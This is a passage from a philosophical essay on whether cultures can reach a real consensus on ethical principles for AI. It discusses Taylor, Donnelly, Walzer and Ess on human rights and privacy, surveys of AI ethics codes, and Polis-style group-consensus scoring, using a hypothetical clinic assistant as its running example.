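The first concerns the legal form. Western countries usually rely on judges to protect basic freedoms, partly because many people there respect courts. Taylor asks whether other societies could rely on whichever institutions have the greatest moral standing. In Thailand this was the monarchy. After the army used violence against protesters in 1973 and 1992, King Bhumibol helped restore civilian government. *Toward a Buddhist social ethics* also credits him with a part in the resignations of Thanom Kittikachorn in 1973 and Suchinda Kraprayoon in 1992. Taylor links his authority to the old idea of the *dharmaraja*, a king whose task is to establish *dharma*, or moral order, in the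 world.

Taylor says that people can also use the monarchy's authority against democracy. In 1976, right-wing groups attacked democratic leaders under the slogan "nation, king and religion", and a coup that October overthrew the constitution. Carnegie Council's *Authoritarian Culture and the Struggle for Human Rights in Thailand* (1995) describes the same tension in much older Thai law, which both limited the king's unjust power and gave him godlike status. Taylor wondered whether Thais could reliably tie the monarchy's authority to constitutional government. Later events are discouraging, since the army seized power again in 2006 and 2014, and the same king formally endorsed the new rulers both times. The example shows that an institution's prestige does not make it a dependable guardian of rights, though a court can fail in this way too.

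The second example concerns the justification for human rights. A common Western argument starts from the dignity of a free individual, which Buddhists who seek to overcome attachment to the self may find difficult to accept. In the English version of the essay, published in *The East Asian Challenge for Human Rights* (1999), Taylor describes Thai reformers who reach similar norms by another route. They hold that each person must take responsibility for their own enlightenment, and that the Buddhist commitment to nonviolence requires respect for other people's autonomy and as little coercion as possible. A government that accepted both points would have reason not to jail peaceful critics, without anyone having to argue that the critics possess rights.

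This is a better example than the monarchy because the reasons support the norm directly, instead of depending on what one powerful person decides. It doesn't show how many Thai Buddhists accept the argument, though. In *Are There "Human Rights" in Buddhism?*, Damien Keown notes that leading Buddhists now routinely use the language of rights, but that over the centuries Buddhists had made little intellectual effort to explain or defend such rights. The reformers are therefore using old ideas to make a new argument. *An Overlapping Consensus* (2004) credits Taylor with distinguishing a tradition from a comprehensive doctrine. The distinction helps here because people can draw different doctrines from one tradition, and some may support human rights while others do not.

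### Agreeing on cases instead

People who cannot agree on any principle may still agree on what to do. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorized agreement in a 1995 *Harvard Law Review* article. For example, one person may want to protect an endangered species because it could yield medicines, another because the ecosystem depends on it, and a third because humans have duties to nature. They can pass a law protecting the species without deciding which reason is right.

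When people disagree, Rawls looks for a more abstract idea that they share, such as society as a system of fair cooperation, whereas Sunstein suggests that they discuss something more specific and say less about theory. Sunstein thinks this lets people show respect for each other's deepest beliefs, and that people lose less when a court rules against them in a particular case than when it rejects their whole philosophy.

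However, agreement on past cases may not settle the next one. Suppose the patients' advocate thinks the patient's wishes should decide, while the son thinks the clinic should do whatever will hurt the patient least. They agree that the clinic should tell a woman who wants to know and would suffer more from uncertainty, and that it should not tell a frail man who has asked not to know. Then another woman who wants to know falls into a severe depression, and her doctor fears what the news would do to her. The advocate would tell her and the son would wait. Their earlier agreement was real, but the clinic can't use it to choose between their reasons, because both reasons supported the same decision in each case.

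Sunstein would probably answer that people can deal with the third case when it arises. That works for a hospital committee that meets every month, but less well for someone who must write a policy in advance for thousands of patients, because the policy has to cover cases nobody has discussed. Agreement on cases is still useful evidence, since it rules out any principle that gets those cases wrong.

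### Human rights as a shared core

Human rights are the leading candidate for a shared core across cultures, meaning the principles that every party to a consensus accepts. People often call human rights universal but mean different things by it. Donnelly distinguishes several senses of "universal" and defends only some of them.

| Sense in which human rights might be universal | Donnelly's view |
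|---|---|
| Anthropological: most societies have had them for most of history | False |
| Functional: they are the best remedy yet found for threats that now exist almost everywhere | True, for now |
| International legal: almost all states accept them in law | True, as long as states continue to do so |
| Overlapping consensus: followers of most leading doctrines endorse them for their own reasons | Mostly true, and becoming more so |
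| Ontological: a single moral foundation supports them at all times and places | Logically possible but very implausible |

Donnelly rejects the anthropological claim because he distinguishes a human right from the value it protects. A human right is an equal entitlement that a person has simply as a human being and can use against their own society. He finds that an Islamic "right to life" is a divine command not to kill, and that a "right to freedom of expression" is a duty to speak the truth. He finds no human rights in ancient Greece or medieval Europe either. His view is consistent with Curry and colleagues' study of 60 societies, which found nearly universal approval of helping kin and respecting property, because such approval does not imply that anyone has an equal right to either.

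His functional argument is that modern states and markets broke up the communities that once protected people, and that individual rights have worked better than the alternatives tried since, such as state socialism. He infers that people need such rights wherever states and markets have had this effect, whatever the local culture. He allows that in some Indigenous communities without this history, human rights might be unnecessary or even harmful. His comparison is persuasive when the alternative is dictatorship, but the claim that "nothing better has been devised" is weaker because governments have seriously tried so few alternatives.

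Most states have ratified the main human rights treaties, but counting ratifications can hide major disagreements because governments sometimes join with large exceptions. In January 2006, the six main treaties had an average of 165 parties, about 85% of the world's states. Every state except Somalia and the United States had joined the children's rights convention, and Somalia has joined since. Saudi Arabia counts as a party to the convention on discrimination against women, but when it joined in 2000, it declared that it would not observe any term that conflicted with Islamic law.

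Donnelly's strongest argument is that doctrines can change. Jeremy Bentham called natural rights "simple nonsense", yet many later utilitarians have defended human rights as rules that increase well-being. Thomas Aquinas had no concept of natural rights, but Maritain, one of his modern followers, championed them. Gandhi reinterpreted Hindu tradition, including its caste system, to support equality. These cases are good evidence that a doctrine's past does not prevent its followers from endorsing rights.

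They are weaker evidence that most people endorse rights now. Donnelly says that ordinary people usually choose human rights when they get the chance, and that the Universal Declaration is a good first approximation of the list they would draw up after much reflection. He offers no survey of people in different countries, and puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks those who chose rights were pressured. The growing divergence that Jackson and Medvedev found in the World Values Survey does not refute him, since the Declaration mentions neither homosexuality nor euthanasia, but it suggests that people who agreed on the Declaration would still disagree on some of the issues that divide them most.

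### A short list or a thin justification

The Declaration was contested from the start. In *Foreign Affairs*, Michael Ignatieff recalls that Saudi Arabia refused to support it because of Article 16, on marriage, and Article 18, which protects the freedom to change one's religion. He thinks later attempts to merge Islamic and Western ideas have been "bland and unconvincing" because each side gave up what was vital to it. Ignatieff favours a short list of rights that protects people mainly from violence and abuse.

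The philosopher Joshua Cohen replies in *Minimalism About Human Rights* (2004) that this confuses two kinds of minimalism. A list is minimal in substance if it contains few rights. It is minimal in justification if people can accept it without accepting any particular religion or philosophy. Cohen thinks that we need the second kind in a world with many doctrines, but that it gives us no reason to shorten the list. He defends the rights that people need to count as members of their political society, which means that its institutions must take their interests into account. These rights go well beyond protection from torture.

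Cohen asks which norms people could come to support by reasoning within their own traditions, and argues that both Islam and Confucianism have the resources to support a fairly long list. If he included only norms on which existing doctrines already overlap, one group could remove a right by rejecting it, just as one party can remove a comparison from a shared ranking.

This avoids the blandness that worries Ignatieff, but showing that people *could* reach a consensus if they interpreted their traditions well is much harder than surveying whether they already have one. The proposal may also require some people to change more than others. A liberal who already accepts the list has little to revise, while a conservative Muslim might have to rethink apostasy and a conservative Confucian the authority of parents. Cohen could answer that Western doctrines have already made comparable changes,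 as Donnelly's history shows. That is a fair reply to the charge of bias, but it doesn't tell us whether the other traditions will change too.

### Is the language of rights Western?

Lee Kuan Yew, the first prime minister of Singapore, argued that the American emphasis on individual rights had made society less orderly. Taylor reconstructs the wider worry that people who think mainly about what they can claim from others may forget what they owe, and that the trust holding a community together may weaken. Taylor notes that many people in the West share this worry, so it does not cleanly divide cultures. Views also differ within Asia. HURIGHTS OSAKA's *Unforced Consensus and Dialogue* (1997) reports that the region's non-governmental organisations opposed the "Asian concept" of human rights that others were promoting.

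Taylor accepts that the language of rights has Western roots. A right to life differs from a rule against killing because the right belongs to someone, who can help to enforce it and can usually waive it. European lawyers gave such rights a larger role than lawyers elsewhere did, and in the seventeenth century philosophers made them the foundation of a theory of society. Taylor answers the objection by separating the norm from its legal form and from the philosophy behind it. A society could protect people from arbitrary killing without relying on individual claims in court, or allow such claims without adopting the philosophy of the independent individual. But he thinks any legal form must protect the basic freedoms, and he rejects Lee's own version for Singapore because there was too much evidence that the government stifled dissent.

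Donnelly answers the same objection differently. He says rights arose in the West because modern states and markets arose there first, and that Western culture had no special tendency towards rights. An invention can be useful far from where it was made, so its origin is weak evidence about who should adopt it.

Donnelly and Taylor disagree about what people need to share. In the Carnegie Council's *Sources of Human Rights in Asian Cultures* (1996), a workshop report, Donnelly says that Buddhist nonviolence, the Islamic idea of community and the Confucian virtue of humanity can support "functional equivalents" but are not themselves sources of human rights. He thinks a human right must be an entitlement that every individual holds equally, while Taylor treats that entitlement as part of a legal form that might vary.

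In the clinic, suppose everyone agrees that doctors must not deceive patients. If the woman has a right to the truth, she can insist on it or let the doctor speak to her son instead. If the doctor merely has a duty, somebody else may be able to release him from it, and the son might claim that role as head of the family. Changing the legal form can therefore change who decides, which is what the son and the patients' advocate disagree about. Taylor's separation works well for a norm against torture, because almost nobody thinks the victim's family could give permission, but less well where people dispute who has authority over a decision.

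Taylor also doesn't say what to do when a culture rejects the norm itself. According to Carnegie Council's *A Proposal for an "Unforced Consensus"* (1996), he advised campaigners for gender equality not to present it as a radical break with the past, since this could provoke a fundamentalist backlash. This is sensible advice about persuasion, but it doesn't settle whether gender equality belongs to the shared core before everyone has been persuaded. Silence may also look like agreement in authoritarian states, where, as another participant, Donald Emmerson, pointed out, people have little room to reach an unforced consensus.

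### How much guidance rights give

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel considers human rights as a possible basis for aligning AI and sees a trade-off. Negative rights, which require others not to harm or interfere with someone, are likely to have wide support but give little guidance. Positive rights, such as rights to education or health care, give more guidance but have less support.

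It is almost a matter of logic that adding a right to a list can rule out previously allowed options and lose the support of someone who accepted the shorter list. The claim that positive rights have less support is less certain. In Donnelly's 2006 figures, the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights had 152 parties and the covenant on civil and political rights had 156. China has ratified only the first and the United States only the second. HURIGHTS OSAKA reports that a 1996 workshop in Seoul called for an end to the exclusive focus on civil and political rights, so that the region's social and economic problems would also receive attention. The covenants do not divide exactly into positive and negative rights, since the civil right to a fair trial requires a government to provide courts and lawyers. But the figures suggest that different rights are controversial in different places.

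Gabriel is more convincing on how little guidance rights give. A machine that is switched off violates no one's negative rights. A clinic assistant that refused to discuss any diagnosis would not torture, enslave or imprison anyone, but it would be useless to the woman and her son. Positive rights give a reason to help her, but her right to health care does not settle whether a nurse, a doctor or a machine should explain the scan.

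### From states to machines

Even complete agreement on human rights would not produce rules for AI systems, because human rights law mainly binds states. A state that signs a treaty takes on duties, and it has courts, police and taxes to carry them out. Donnelly stresses that enforcement still depends almost entirely on states. The company behind the clinic assistant has signed no human rights treaty, and the assistant is not a legal person that could sign one. Under the United Nations *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), companies should respect human rights, but the principles are not legally binding and leave most details open.

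Many rights also have limits that only an institution can apply. A government may restrict free speech if the restriction has a basis in law and is necessary for certain purposes, such as protecting other people's reputations. A court can hear both sides, ask for evidence and explain its judgment, and the losing side may be able to appeal. An assistant asked for an angry letter about a neighbour usually has only one person's account and must answer within seconds. The principle "respect freedom of expression" does not settle whether it should help. If it refuses, the user can still write the letter, so it has not censored anyone as a state does. But if most people relied on one assistant for their writing, its refusals might matter as much as some laws. Donnelly acknowledges that human rights may not adequately remedy every new threat, and he mentions private economic power as a worrying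 example.

The Council of Europe's Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine (1997) addresses the clinic's problem more directly. It entitles people to know any information collected about their health, and it requires others to respect their wish not to know. The law may restrict both rights in exceptional cases, in the patient's interests. The convention applies only in countries that have ratified it, where it rules out a policy of always telling the family first and keeping the patient uninformed. But the son may say that his mother's case is exceptional. A state can define the exception and decide who may invoke it, but the company would still have to decide how the assistant asks the woman what she wants to know, and what it says to her son while it waits for her answer.

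## One principle, several cultural readings

Suppose the company behind the clinic assistant adopts the principle "respect the patient's privacy" everywhere. The patients' advocate takes this to mean that nobody, including the son, hears about the scan without the woman's permission. The son takes it to mean that the hospital deals with the family and keeps everyone else out. Taylor let the legal form and justification of a norm vary while the norm stayed the same. Here, the advocate and the son accept the same principle but disagree about what it requires, so they may share only its wording and not a norm.

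### Thin and thick moralities

The American political philosopher Michael Walzer begins *Thick and Thin* (1994) with television pictures of people marching in Prague in 1989, some with signs that read "Truth" and "Justice". He understood the signs at once and could have joined the march, although he and the marchers might have disagreed about how to run a health service. The student blog post *the dangers of walzer* quotes his account of what "justice" meant there, which starts with "an end to arbitrary arrests". The blogger complains that Walzer speaks for people he never asked. The complaint is fair, but Walzer's claim is modest, and someone could have checked it by asking the marchers.

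A thick morality, in Walzer's sense, is bound up with a people's history, stories and institutions. A thin morality is the small part of their thick moralities that people from different places recognise as shared, usually when they face something like tyranny or brutality. In *Will We March with the World's Children*, Rector quotes Walzer's view that moral terms have "minimal and maximal meanings", which suit different contexts.

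Walzer thinks that people begin with thick moralities and later discover the overlap, rather than beginning with a thin morality to which each culture adds details. Law & Liberty's *Defending Liberalism through Thick and Thin* quotes his description of the thin morality as "reiterated features of particular thick or maximal moralities". On this view, nobody lives by the thin morality alone, and nobody could work out the rest from it.

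In *Nation and Universe*, Walzer (1989) distinguishes two kinds of universalism. Covering-law universalism holds that there is one true law for everyone, and that whoever learns it first should teach the others. He illustrates the other kind, reiterative universalism, with the prophet Amos, who tells the Israelites that God led them out of Egypt but also led the Philistines and the Syrians out of other lands. Each people has its own liberation, and these liberations need not be alike. But something must make them all liberations, and it is hard to say what without appealing to a covering law.

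### A Thai café on the internet

Soraj Hongladarom, a philosopher at Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok, used Walzer's distinction in *Global culture, local cultures and the internet* (1999) to ask whether the internet would make the world's cultures alike. He examined two discussions in a Thai newsgroup, one about the country's political leaders and one about whether members should write in Thai. He concluded that the internet reproduced existing cultural boundaries, but also created a cosmopolitan culture that strangers could use to communicate and that had no thick background of its own.

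His later article, *Negotiating the Global and the Local* (2000), describes pantip.com, a Thai website with fourteen discussion "tables". Several of its eight rules would suit a forum anywhere, such as those against foul language and against posting someone's phone number to cause trouble. But the first rule banned criticism of the King and his family. Members reported posts that broke the rules, and the webmaster moved them to a "trash" page, where anyone could still read them. Hongladarom argues that the ban did not restrict free speech, because free discussion needs a functioning community and the monarchy helped hold this one together.

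The website is good evidence that a global medium leaves room for local rules. It is weaker evidence that Thais have their own reading of free speech. Thai criminal law punishes insults to the King with up to fifteen years in prison, so even a webmaster who disliked the rule would have needed it. Also, only about 1% of Thais were online at the time, and almost all of them were middle class.

Hongladarom also discusses intellectual property. Thai artists did not traditionally claim the great Buddha images they made as their own, and writers and musicians gave their work to the community. The idea that creators own their work came later, with global trade. He suggests that Asian countries can adopt the parts of intellectual property that trade requires without the Western philosophy behind them, which would make intellectual property a thin value. But if a country kept such a rule only because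 its trading partners insisted on it, the rule would be a truce and would be little evidence of what anyone values.

### Pointing towards one thing

Ess, a philosopher of digital ethics at the University of Oslo, took Hongladarom's research on Thai newsgroups as an early model. He wanted a position between relativism and the view that one culture's norms bind everybody, and found it in Aristotle's remarks on the word "healthy".

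An apple is healthy because it helps to produce health, and an appetite is healthy because it is a sign of health. Both uses of "healthy" refer to one thing, the health of a body. Aristotle's phrase for this relation is *pros hen*, "towards one". The word does not name a property that the apple and the appetite share, but it isn't simply ambiguous like "bat", which can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment.

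In the same way, Ess argues, practices in two cultures can be interpretations or applications of one principle without sharing an identical element. He thinks this approach preserves more of the difference between cultures than a search for common ground, which keeps whatever is identical and may leave out the rest.

One of Ess's examples comes from the committee that wrote the Association of Internet Researchers' first ethics guidelines. Norway restricted recording people in public places more tightly than the United States did. Ess and his colleagues noticed that the reasoning in both countries depended on what the people being recorded could expect, so they treated the two rules as applications of one norm. This is convincing, but it doesn't quite support the larger claim, because "respect people's expectations" is an identical element in both countries' reasoning, even though Norwegians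 and Americans expect different things.

No formula determines whether two practices point towards the same principle. Ess thinks the decision requires *phronēsis*, Aristotle's term for practical judgment, the ability to see what a general principle requires in a particular situation. People develop it through practice, and two people who have it may still disagree. Ess compares someone with *phronēsis* to the ship's pilot in Plato's *Republic*, who can notice an error and correct it.

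The comparison with health also shows a weakness in the proposal. A doctor can find out whether a body is healthy without first deciding which apples are healthy, so we can check the other uses of the word against the health of the body. Privacy and fairness have nothing comparable that we can examine independently. If one culture's reading is primary, the others become approximations to it, which Ess wants to avoid. If no reading is primary, he needs another account of what they all refer to.

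Ess (2021), in *2021 Summer Issue Special*, reports several attempts to provide a shared aim. Anne Boily objects that Aristotle relied on a fixed human nature with built-in purposes, and suggests that a shared aim might instead emerge gradually from dialogue. Hongladarom looks for it in the social conditions that people share at a particular time, including the need to trade and communicate. Ayesha Gautam and Deepa Singh recommend *samvād*, an Indian tradition of structured dialogue, and would let the context shape the relationship between the parties instead of starting from fixed principles. These proposals make the theory less dependent on Aristotle, but people still have to find or build the shared aim before they can use it to check anyone's reading.

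### Whether Rawls offers only a truce

Ess presents his view as an improvement on Rawls. He says Rawls's overlapping consensus supports a "modus vivendi pluralism" in which groups live side by side without much contact. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), two years before the lecture Ess cites, Rawls had already rejected the objection that such a consensus was a mere modus vivendi. Rawls is right about his own theory, because the parties to an overlapping consensus support it for moral reasons, which distinguishes it from a truce.

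Part of the criticism still holds, because Rawls says less about what to do when people from different cultures read one principle differently. In *Cybernetic Pluralism in an Emerging Global Information and Computing Ethics* (2007), Ess adds that he and Hongladarom want a dialogue that extends beyond liberal states and lets participants bring their own backgrounds. He also repeats Richard Madsen and Tracy Strong's warning that if we assume all reasonable people share certain understandings, we may start to treat those who don't as less than human. Rawls's use of the word "reasonable" makes this mistake easier, though he never recommended treating people that way.

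The two theories are more compatible than Ess suggests, because an overlapping consensus is about why people accept a principle, while a pros hen relation is about what they think it requires. The advocate and the son could differ in both ways.

### Privacy for a person or a family

Ess develops the example of privacy furthest. In Germany and the United States, he says, privacy is mainly an individual good, and individuals have a right to it. The two countries apply this right differently. Ess describes the European approach as based on rights and duties, and the American one as focused more on costs and benefits. Germany's constitutional court held in 1983 that people have a right to decide how others use their personal data, while American federal law covers particular kinds of records, such as medical records, and leaves more to the market.

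According to Ess, people in China and Thailand have mainly protected the privacy of the family or group. Confucian thought defines a person through relationships with others. In Buddhist thought, the separate self is an illusion that causes suffering, so guarding it from others may seem misguided. In some traditions, a wish for individual privacy could even seem shameful. Ess still thinks people in all four countries orient their practices towards privacy.

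Ess's contrast needs some qualification. ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020), in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, say that people often make broad claims about an East-West difference over privacy without much evidence. They note that Chinese authorities banned 100 apps in November 2019 for failing to meet data privacy standards. Ess himself reports, in *East–West Perspectives on Privacy, Ethical Pluralism and Global Information Ethics*, that young people in Japan, Thailand and China increasingly insist on individual privacy. Thailand passed a general data protection law in 2019 and China followed in 2021, and both laws give rights to individuals, not families. Many citizens of these countries have therefore moved away from the tradition of family privacy.

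Privacy protection in China also works better against companies than against the state. A shopper can now complain about a company that misuses her data, but she has no independent court to stop the security services from reading her messages. The lack of such a court limits privacy whether it is understood as belonging to the individual or to the family.

Ess also reports that governments in Thailand, China and Hong Kong justified data protection mainly as a way to help online commerce. This is a problem for his interpretation, because a law that protects customers' data only to keep them shopping may be aimed at trade and merely resemble a law aimed at privacy.

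### Five principles in 84 documents

If cultures may interpret a principle however they like, they may share nothing but its name. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues discuss a related objection that the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong (not the David Wong who defends pluralistic relativism) raised in 2009. He warned that norms with a different justification in each culture might become too thin to have any moral content. They reply, following Johnny Søraker, that a norm is more robust when people can support it from several philosophies. This answers the worry that the agreement would be fragile, but it doesn't show that the norm has any content, since followers of ten traditions could firmly support "be fair" and still permit opposite things.

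Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena examined 84 codes of ethics for AI in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019). No principle appeared in every document, but five appeared in more than half: transparency (73 documents), justice and fairness (68), avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). The documents differed on what these principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to carry them out. Under justice, for example, some covered preventing bias, some the right to challenge a decision, and others fair access to the benefits of AI.

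More than a third of the documents came from the United States and Britain, and the researchers found few from Africa, Latin America and Central Asia. The counts therefore show which words were popular among organisations that publish codes, and most of the world's cultures had little part in choosing those words.

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt compares these codes with medical ethics, which has similar principles. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health. They also have a long professional history, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and courts and professional bodies that hold them to account. AI developers lack most of this. Mittelstadt argues that agreement on words such as "fairness" may therefore hide political and moral disagreements that appear when someone has to apply them. His comparison fits Aristotle's example, since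 doctors have a patient's body to check their readings against. But their shared aim doesn't settle everything, since the doctors surveyed in 1961 and 1979 presumably all cared about their patients' health, yet the two groups followed opposite policies on telling patients they had cancer.

An agreement between governments might reflect deeper consensus, because their representatives negotiate the wording. In November 2021, UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which is not legally binding. It contains familiar principles such as privacy and fairness, along with a more specific provision that nobody should use AI systems for social scoring or mass surveillance.

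China was one of the states that adopted it, although Western critics often treat its social credit system as the standard example of social scoring. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues, this is partly a misunderstanding. The system is a set of separate schemes, many aimed at problems such as fraud and local corruption, and does not give every citizen a single score. So the text alone doesn't show whether China's government agreed to the provision in good faith or because it could say that "social scoring" described nothing it did.

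UNESCO has since given governments a Readiness Assessment Methodology, a set of questions about their laws, institutions and technical capacity. An assessment can show that a country has a data protection law, but finding out whether privacy means the same thing in two countries would require comparing what their officials and courts decide in similar cases.

Younas (2025), in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, is more optimistic. He looked at a database of over 100 AI ethics frameworks and found "deep ethical convergence" on ten themes, which he identified by reading the database's keywords himself. He accepts that fairness may come from equity in one tradition, social harmony in another and divine justice in a third. He thinks it matters more that they all recognise fairness as a question worth addressing together, but traditions can agree on that and still disagree about what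 is fair. Younas also takes the similarities between many frameworks as a sign of dialogue between regions, though simple copying would produce the same similarities.

### A test for verbal agreement

People who have to judge whether two readings belong to one principle would find it easier with something definite to look for. A local reading is more than a verbal agreement if it meets two conditions:

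- **Central cases:** both readings condemn the same central cases, the ones people would use to explain the principle to someone who had never heard of it.
- **Recognition:** each side can recognise the other's practice as serving the principle, even if it would not adopt that practice itself.

Walzer's marchers illustrate the condition about central cases. Someone who thought justice allowed the police to arrest people arbitrarily would not have been marching for the same thing as the others. When applying this condition, the two sides should choose the cases before they compare answers, or either could dismiss an awkward case as marginal. They must also describe the cases without using the disputed word. Everyone condemns "violations of privacy", so asking about those would not show whether the two sides mean the same thing by "privacy".

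Recognition is also needed because people can condemn the same cases for unrelated reasons. Two hotels might destroy their guest records, one to protect its guests and the other to hide income from the tax office. Both managers would condemn a clerk who sold the records, but a guest who learned the reasons would not see the tax evader's practice as serving privacy. Data protection laws made to promote commerce are harder to judge. A German could reasonably recognise Thailand's law as serving privacy if Thai officials enforced it even when this cost businesses money.

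The table applies the first condition to privacy, using invented cases.

| Case | Privacy as an individual good | Privacy as a family good |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger secretly films a family at home and sells the film | Wrong | Wrong |
| The clinic sends the woman's scan to her employer | Wrong | Wrong |
| Officials read a family's messages to look for critics of the government | Wrong | Wrong, if the family's privacy holds against the state |
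| Parents read their adult daughter's diary | Wrong | Permissible |

If the secret film and the scan are the central cases, both readings pass. A defender of individual privacy may insist that the diary is central too, because much of the value of privacy is being able to keep something from the people closest to you. In that case the shared principle is narrower than the word "privacy" suggests, something like "outsiders must not expose people's private lives". A reading that lets officials search a family's messages for critics fails, because most people who defend privacy would consider that case among the most central.

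Recognition may work in only one direction. A German can easily see that a Thai family is protecting its privacy when it tells no one outside the household about an illness. A grandfather who thinks it shameful to hide things from relatives may see his granddaughter's locked diary only as secrecy. The granddaughter may recognise both practices as privacy. The test can therefore give different results within one family, and whoever runs it has to decide whose recognition counts.

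In the clinic example, the test gives the same result as the shared ranking. The advocate and the son agree about the employer, but not about whether to ask the woman beforehand or tell her family first. If the company defended either policy by saying everyone agrees on privacy, it would be relying on the part of the principle they don't share.

Fairness gives similar results. Suppose a bank's program rejects applicants with surnames common in an ethnic minority, although their financial records are identical to those of people it approves. This is a clear case of unfairness. Now suppose the bank corrects the program, and the new version can predict perfectly who will repay a loan. In one group of 100 applicants, 60 would repay, while in another group of 100, which is poorer because of past discrimination, 30 would.

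One reading of fairness is to treat people alike if they have the same prospects of repaying, so the bank approves 60 applicants from the first group and 30 from the second. Another is to give both groups the same access to credit. If the bank still makes 90 loans, it approves 45 from each group, and therefore refuses 15 people who would have repaid and lends to 15 who will not repay. Supporters of both readings condemn rejecting applicants because of their surnames. They can recognise each other's aims: one side wants to judge people on their own prospects, and the other wants to make up for an old wrong. Both value fairness but disagree about what it requires, and people within a single country often disagree in the same way.

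The outcome is different if an official says that fairness means social harmony, and that lending to the minority would upset the majority. His reading allows lenders to reject applicants by surname, so he shares only the word "fairness", not the principle. A Confucian could reply that a society which humiliates some of its members is not harmonious, so this is not a judgment on Confucian thought. The test applies to what a particular reading permits, whichever tradition it comes from.

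It also helps with principles so general that almost anything serves them. Ess reports Rockwell Clancy's argument that China's social credit system and Western privacy protections both point towards the same aim, a large society that functions. This aim may help to explain why both exist. But a large society can function while its officials read everyone's letters, so people who share the aim need not condemn any of the cases in the table, and they could not use the aim to object to either system.

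### Wong's objections and Ess's replies

Ess discusses three objections from Pak-Hang Wong, who works on Confucian approaches to information ethics. One is that people could misuse pros hen pluralism to justify clear moral evils, with culture as the excuse. Ess accepts this but replies that people can misuse any doctrine. Governments have cited just war theory, for example, to excuse large numbers of civilian deaths as "collateral damage". He adds that good practical judgment includes the ability to recognise and correct mistakes.

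The comparison with just war theory partly works against him. That theory includes a rule against deliberately attacking civilians, which critics can quote when a government breaks it. Critics have less to quote from a theory that relies on judgment alone. A list of central cases, chosen in advance, would help by showing where a reading has gone too far.

Wong also objects that the theory allows so many different views of the good that it may lead back to a kind of relativism, in which people tolerate practices that are hard to defend. Ess again answers that people must cultivate judgment and learn from their errors. This is sensible advice for one person over a lifetime, but it does little to help a father and daughter who each think the other has poor judgment.

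The third objection is that pros hen pluralism cannot resolve conflicts, and that people sometimes have to take a stand, for instance against racism, genocide or violence against women. Ess largely agrees. He calls his pluralism one tool among several and says that taking a stand may "shade into an ethical monism". He starts from human freedom and derives from it respect, equality and rights, including a right to disobey. He therefore settles the hardest cases with a value he held before comparing cultures. A Confucian who starts from family relationships might settle some of these cases differently.

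## Asking people: voting, hypothetical choice and deliberation across cultures

A company could ask the people affected, and combine their answers by a rule it announces in advance, when telling them to use good judgment won't settle a dispute. For example, a father and daughter may disagree about what privacy requires and each think the other has poor judgment. The company could let people vote on statements, ask them to choose principles without knowing whom the principles will favour, or help them talk until most of them accept a text. Researchers have tried all three methods on rules for AI, at first within one country and more recently across several.

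### Counting votes

The oldest difficulty in social choice, the study of rules for combining people's preferences, is that majority voting can fail to produce a winner, even with only three voters. Suppose three members of a clinic's board rank asking the patient beforehand (A), telling only the patient (P) and telling the family first (F). One ranks them A > P > F, another P > F > A, and the last F > A > P. Two of the three prefer A to P, two prefer P to F, and two prefer F to A, so every option loses to another.

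In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem extends well beyond majority voting. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent collective ranking. If such a rule follows the voters whenever they are unanimous, and orders any two options only by how people rank those two, then it makes one voter a dictator.

Organisers can avoid cycles by asking people to agree or disagree with each statement separately and giving each statement a score, since scores can always be ranked. But voters then don't say which of two conflicting statements should take priority, and somebody has to choose the scoring formula.

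The average is the simplest formula, but it can hide a group that disagrees. In the Los Angeles survey, an average of 72% across the four groups thought the physician should tell the patient the diagnosis, but only 47% of Korean Americans did. A company that adopted every statement with 60% support would have adopted this one even though most Korean Americans did not support it.

Polis, an online platform that informed Taiwan's policy on ride-sharing, uses a formula meant to prevent this. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, describe how it works:

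1. Participants write short statements on a topic.
2. They vote on one another's statements by agreeing, disagreeing or passing.
3. The software fills in the missing votes with estimates and places people who voted alike close together on a plane.
4. It divides the people on the plane into groups.
5. It ranks the statements by how much support they have in every group.

The score in the last step is the group-informed consensus. If *A* people in a group agree with a statement, out of *N* who voted on it, the software estimates the chance that a random member agrees as (1 + *A*)/(2 + *N*). It then multiplies the estimates for all the groups:

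score = (1 + A₁)/(2 + N₁) × (1 + A₂)/(2 + N₂) × … × (1 + Aₖ)/(2 + Nₖ)

The added 1 and 2 matter only when there are few votes. Before anyone has voted, the estimate is one half, and a single vote in favour raises it to two thirds rather than the uncorrected 100%. With 95 votes in favour out of 100, the estimate is 94%, close to the uncorrected 95%.

Suppose three equal groups vote on two statements about the clinic assistant, with these invented results:

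| Statement | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Always tell the patient first" | 95% | 95% | 30% | 73% | 0.27 |
| "Ask each patient beforehand whom to tell" | 70% | 70% | 65% | 68% | 0.32 |

The first statement has the higher average but the lower product because its support in group 3 is low. *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, gives this effect as the purpose of the measure. A small group united against a statement can keep it from scoring well, even if everyone else supports it. This resembles the veto that each party has over a shared ranking, except that a lukewarm group only lowers the score.

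Remesh, a platform that the United Nations has used for peacebuilding in Libya, scores a statement by its support in the group that likes it least. The second statement wins under that rule, by 65 to 30. The rule is easy to explain, but it leaves out everyone outside that group. If support for the second statement rose from 70% to 90% in groups 1 and 2, its score would still be 65.

### Who counts as a group

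Both formulas depend on how someone draws the groups. Suppose each group in the example has 100 members, so that 220 people agree with the first statement and 205 with the second. If we divide the same 300 people differently, perhaps by age instead of religion, so that supporters and opponents are spread evenly, the first statement has 73% support in each new group and the second has 68%. With the same votes, the first statement now wins, scoring 0.39 while the second still scores 0.32.

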